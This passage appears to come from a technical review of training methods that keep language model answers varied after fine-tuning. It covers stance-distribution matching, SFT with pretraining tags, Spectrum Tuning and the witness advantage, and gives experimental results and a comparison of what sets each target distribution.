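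For two views that start at 50/50 with a reward gap of 0.2, the ordinary optimum at λ = 0.05 was 98/2. Adding the new penalty with an even target and μ = 1 changes that to 55/45. The mix stays near 55/45 even if λ falls towards zero, because the new penalty still keeps it close to the even target.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, differs from the formula. One judge model decides which prompts involve the chosen value, and another places each answer on a seven-point scale between the two sides. Training then compares the target with recent answers pooled across all those prompts. A model can meet this pooled target by always taking one side on school uniforms and the other on homework. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target arguably more natural, since users see answers to many different questions. But meeting it would not guarantee varied answers for someone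 who asks the same question twenty times.

Dierking and colleagues report two preliminary runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each run rewarded the model for favoring one side of one value and set a target mix of answers for another value. In the first, the model's probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 percent, while the KL divergence from the target mix on the other value fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, mostly because fewer answers were neutral. Both target mixes excluded neutral answers, so this training discourages the balanced answer that Overton pluralism recommends. They leave open whether their method also keeps a model steerable.

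### Protecting the choice of subject during fine-tuning

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* is based on the idea that SFT teaches a model both how to answer well and which topics, places and characters are usual in the instruction data. Developers may not want the model to learn the latter, so the method separates the two with short tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad".

1. During pretraining, tags describing each passage come before it, so the model learns to predict tags as varied as the pretraining text.
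2. During SFT, tags come between the prompt and the answer. The model learns from the answer but almost never from the tags, so its choice of tags should stay much as it was.
3. In use, the model writes some tags and then an answer that fits them. The user sees only the answer.

The researchers pretrained models of three sizes and asked each model for stories. A judge model labelled every story by eight attributes, including location and genre. The table shows the average entropy of the labels.

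| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| SFT with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| SFT with tags, but none written before the story | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The largest model recovered about 85 percent of the variety that ordinary SFT removed, and the smaller two recovered 73 and 56 percent. The variety comes from writing the tags first, because without them the stories were about as uniform as after ordinary SFT (last row).

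On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the two larger tagged models had average scores within about a point of those from ordinary SFT, and the smallest scored slightly higher. Stories from the tagged models were more varied at the same judged quality. The models are small, though, and not all of their variety is appealing. For example, one published story opens in a world with soaring crime and "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

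A further experiment helps show whether the data or the method causes the narrowing. The researchers fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the models' own stories rose and fell with the variety in the data. With tags, topic variety depended much less on the data, and in a similar test, the variety of personas hardly depended on it. Karouzos and colleagues' account of the Olmo 3 models lacked this controlled comparison, which supports their emphasis on data.

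This method requires new pretraining. When the researchers added tags only at the SFT stage, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, closer to ordinary SFT than to the full method. For a developer who already has a finished model and suitable human text, it is much simpler to fine-tune on human answers, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han did to correct both too little and too much variety.

### Who decides the balance

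All these methods need some rule for how probability should be divided among acceptable answers, and they get it from different places.

| Method | What sets the balance |
|---|---|
| DivPO | No fixed target; the developer picks the threshold and the measure of rarity |
| MARA | An even split among answers above the developer's threshold |
| Inverse probability scaling | The reward |
| Spectrum Tuning | The answers in the training data |
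| Witness advantage | The distribution stated in the prompt |
| Stance-distribution matching | A mix of views that the developer writes down |
| SFT with tags | The pretraining text |

Choosing the target distribution is easy for a die or a survey with known results, but for metaphors or political views it requires a judgement about what users should see. An even split gives a view held by 2 percent of people the same weight as one held by 60 percent, while matching the web reproduces whatever people write about most. The witness advantage lets the user choose the distribution, but only when the user can state the probabilities.

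### New tasks and exact instructions

Spectrum Tuning does not train a model for ordinary chat, but Sorensen and colleagues included the Spectrum-tuned Gemma in their human-checked test on chat prompts. On 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, it gave more distinct valid answers than either the developer's tuned model or the base model with example conversations. On 100 prompts from the *Artificial Hivemind* researchers, it did no better than the base model with examples. Many of those prompts set exact requirements, such as a five-word answer, which the model often ignored. On general tests of ability, the Spectrum-tuned models scored about the same as their base models and mostly below the tuned ones, so a developer could not simply replace a chat assistant with one.

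Training with the witness advantage does less harm to instruction following, although it can lower other scores. After Arabi and colleagues trained their model on opinion surveys and draws from an urn, its error on an unseen task about book preferences fell by 61 to 72 percent. The model also improved on prompts that left out the probabilities, so that it had to infer them from details such as a respondent's country. IFEval scores held up, but MMLU scores fell by 2.1 points. The method currently needs a finite list of outcomes, but Arabi and colleagues suggest extending it to free text by measuring how similar answers are.

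None of these experiments used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and few followed a full sequence of training stages. SFT with tags stopped before preference optimisation, and Spectrum Tuning replaced instruction training. Later training with an ordinary reward might narrow either model's range of answers again. DivPO and the witness advantage avoid that risk because a developer can apply them last, to a model that already follows instructions.
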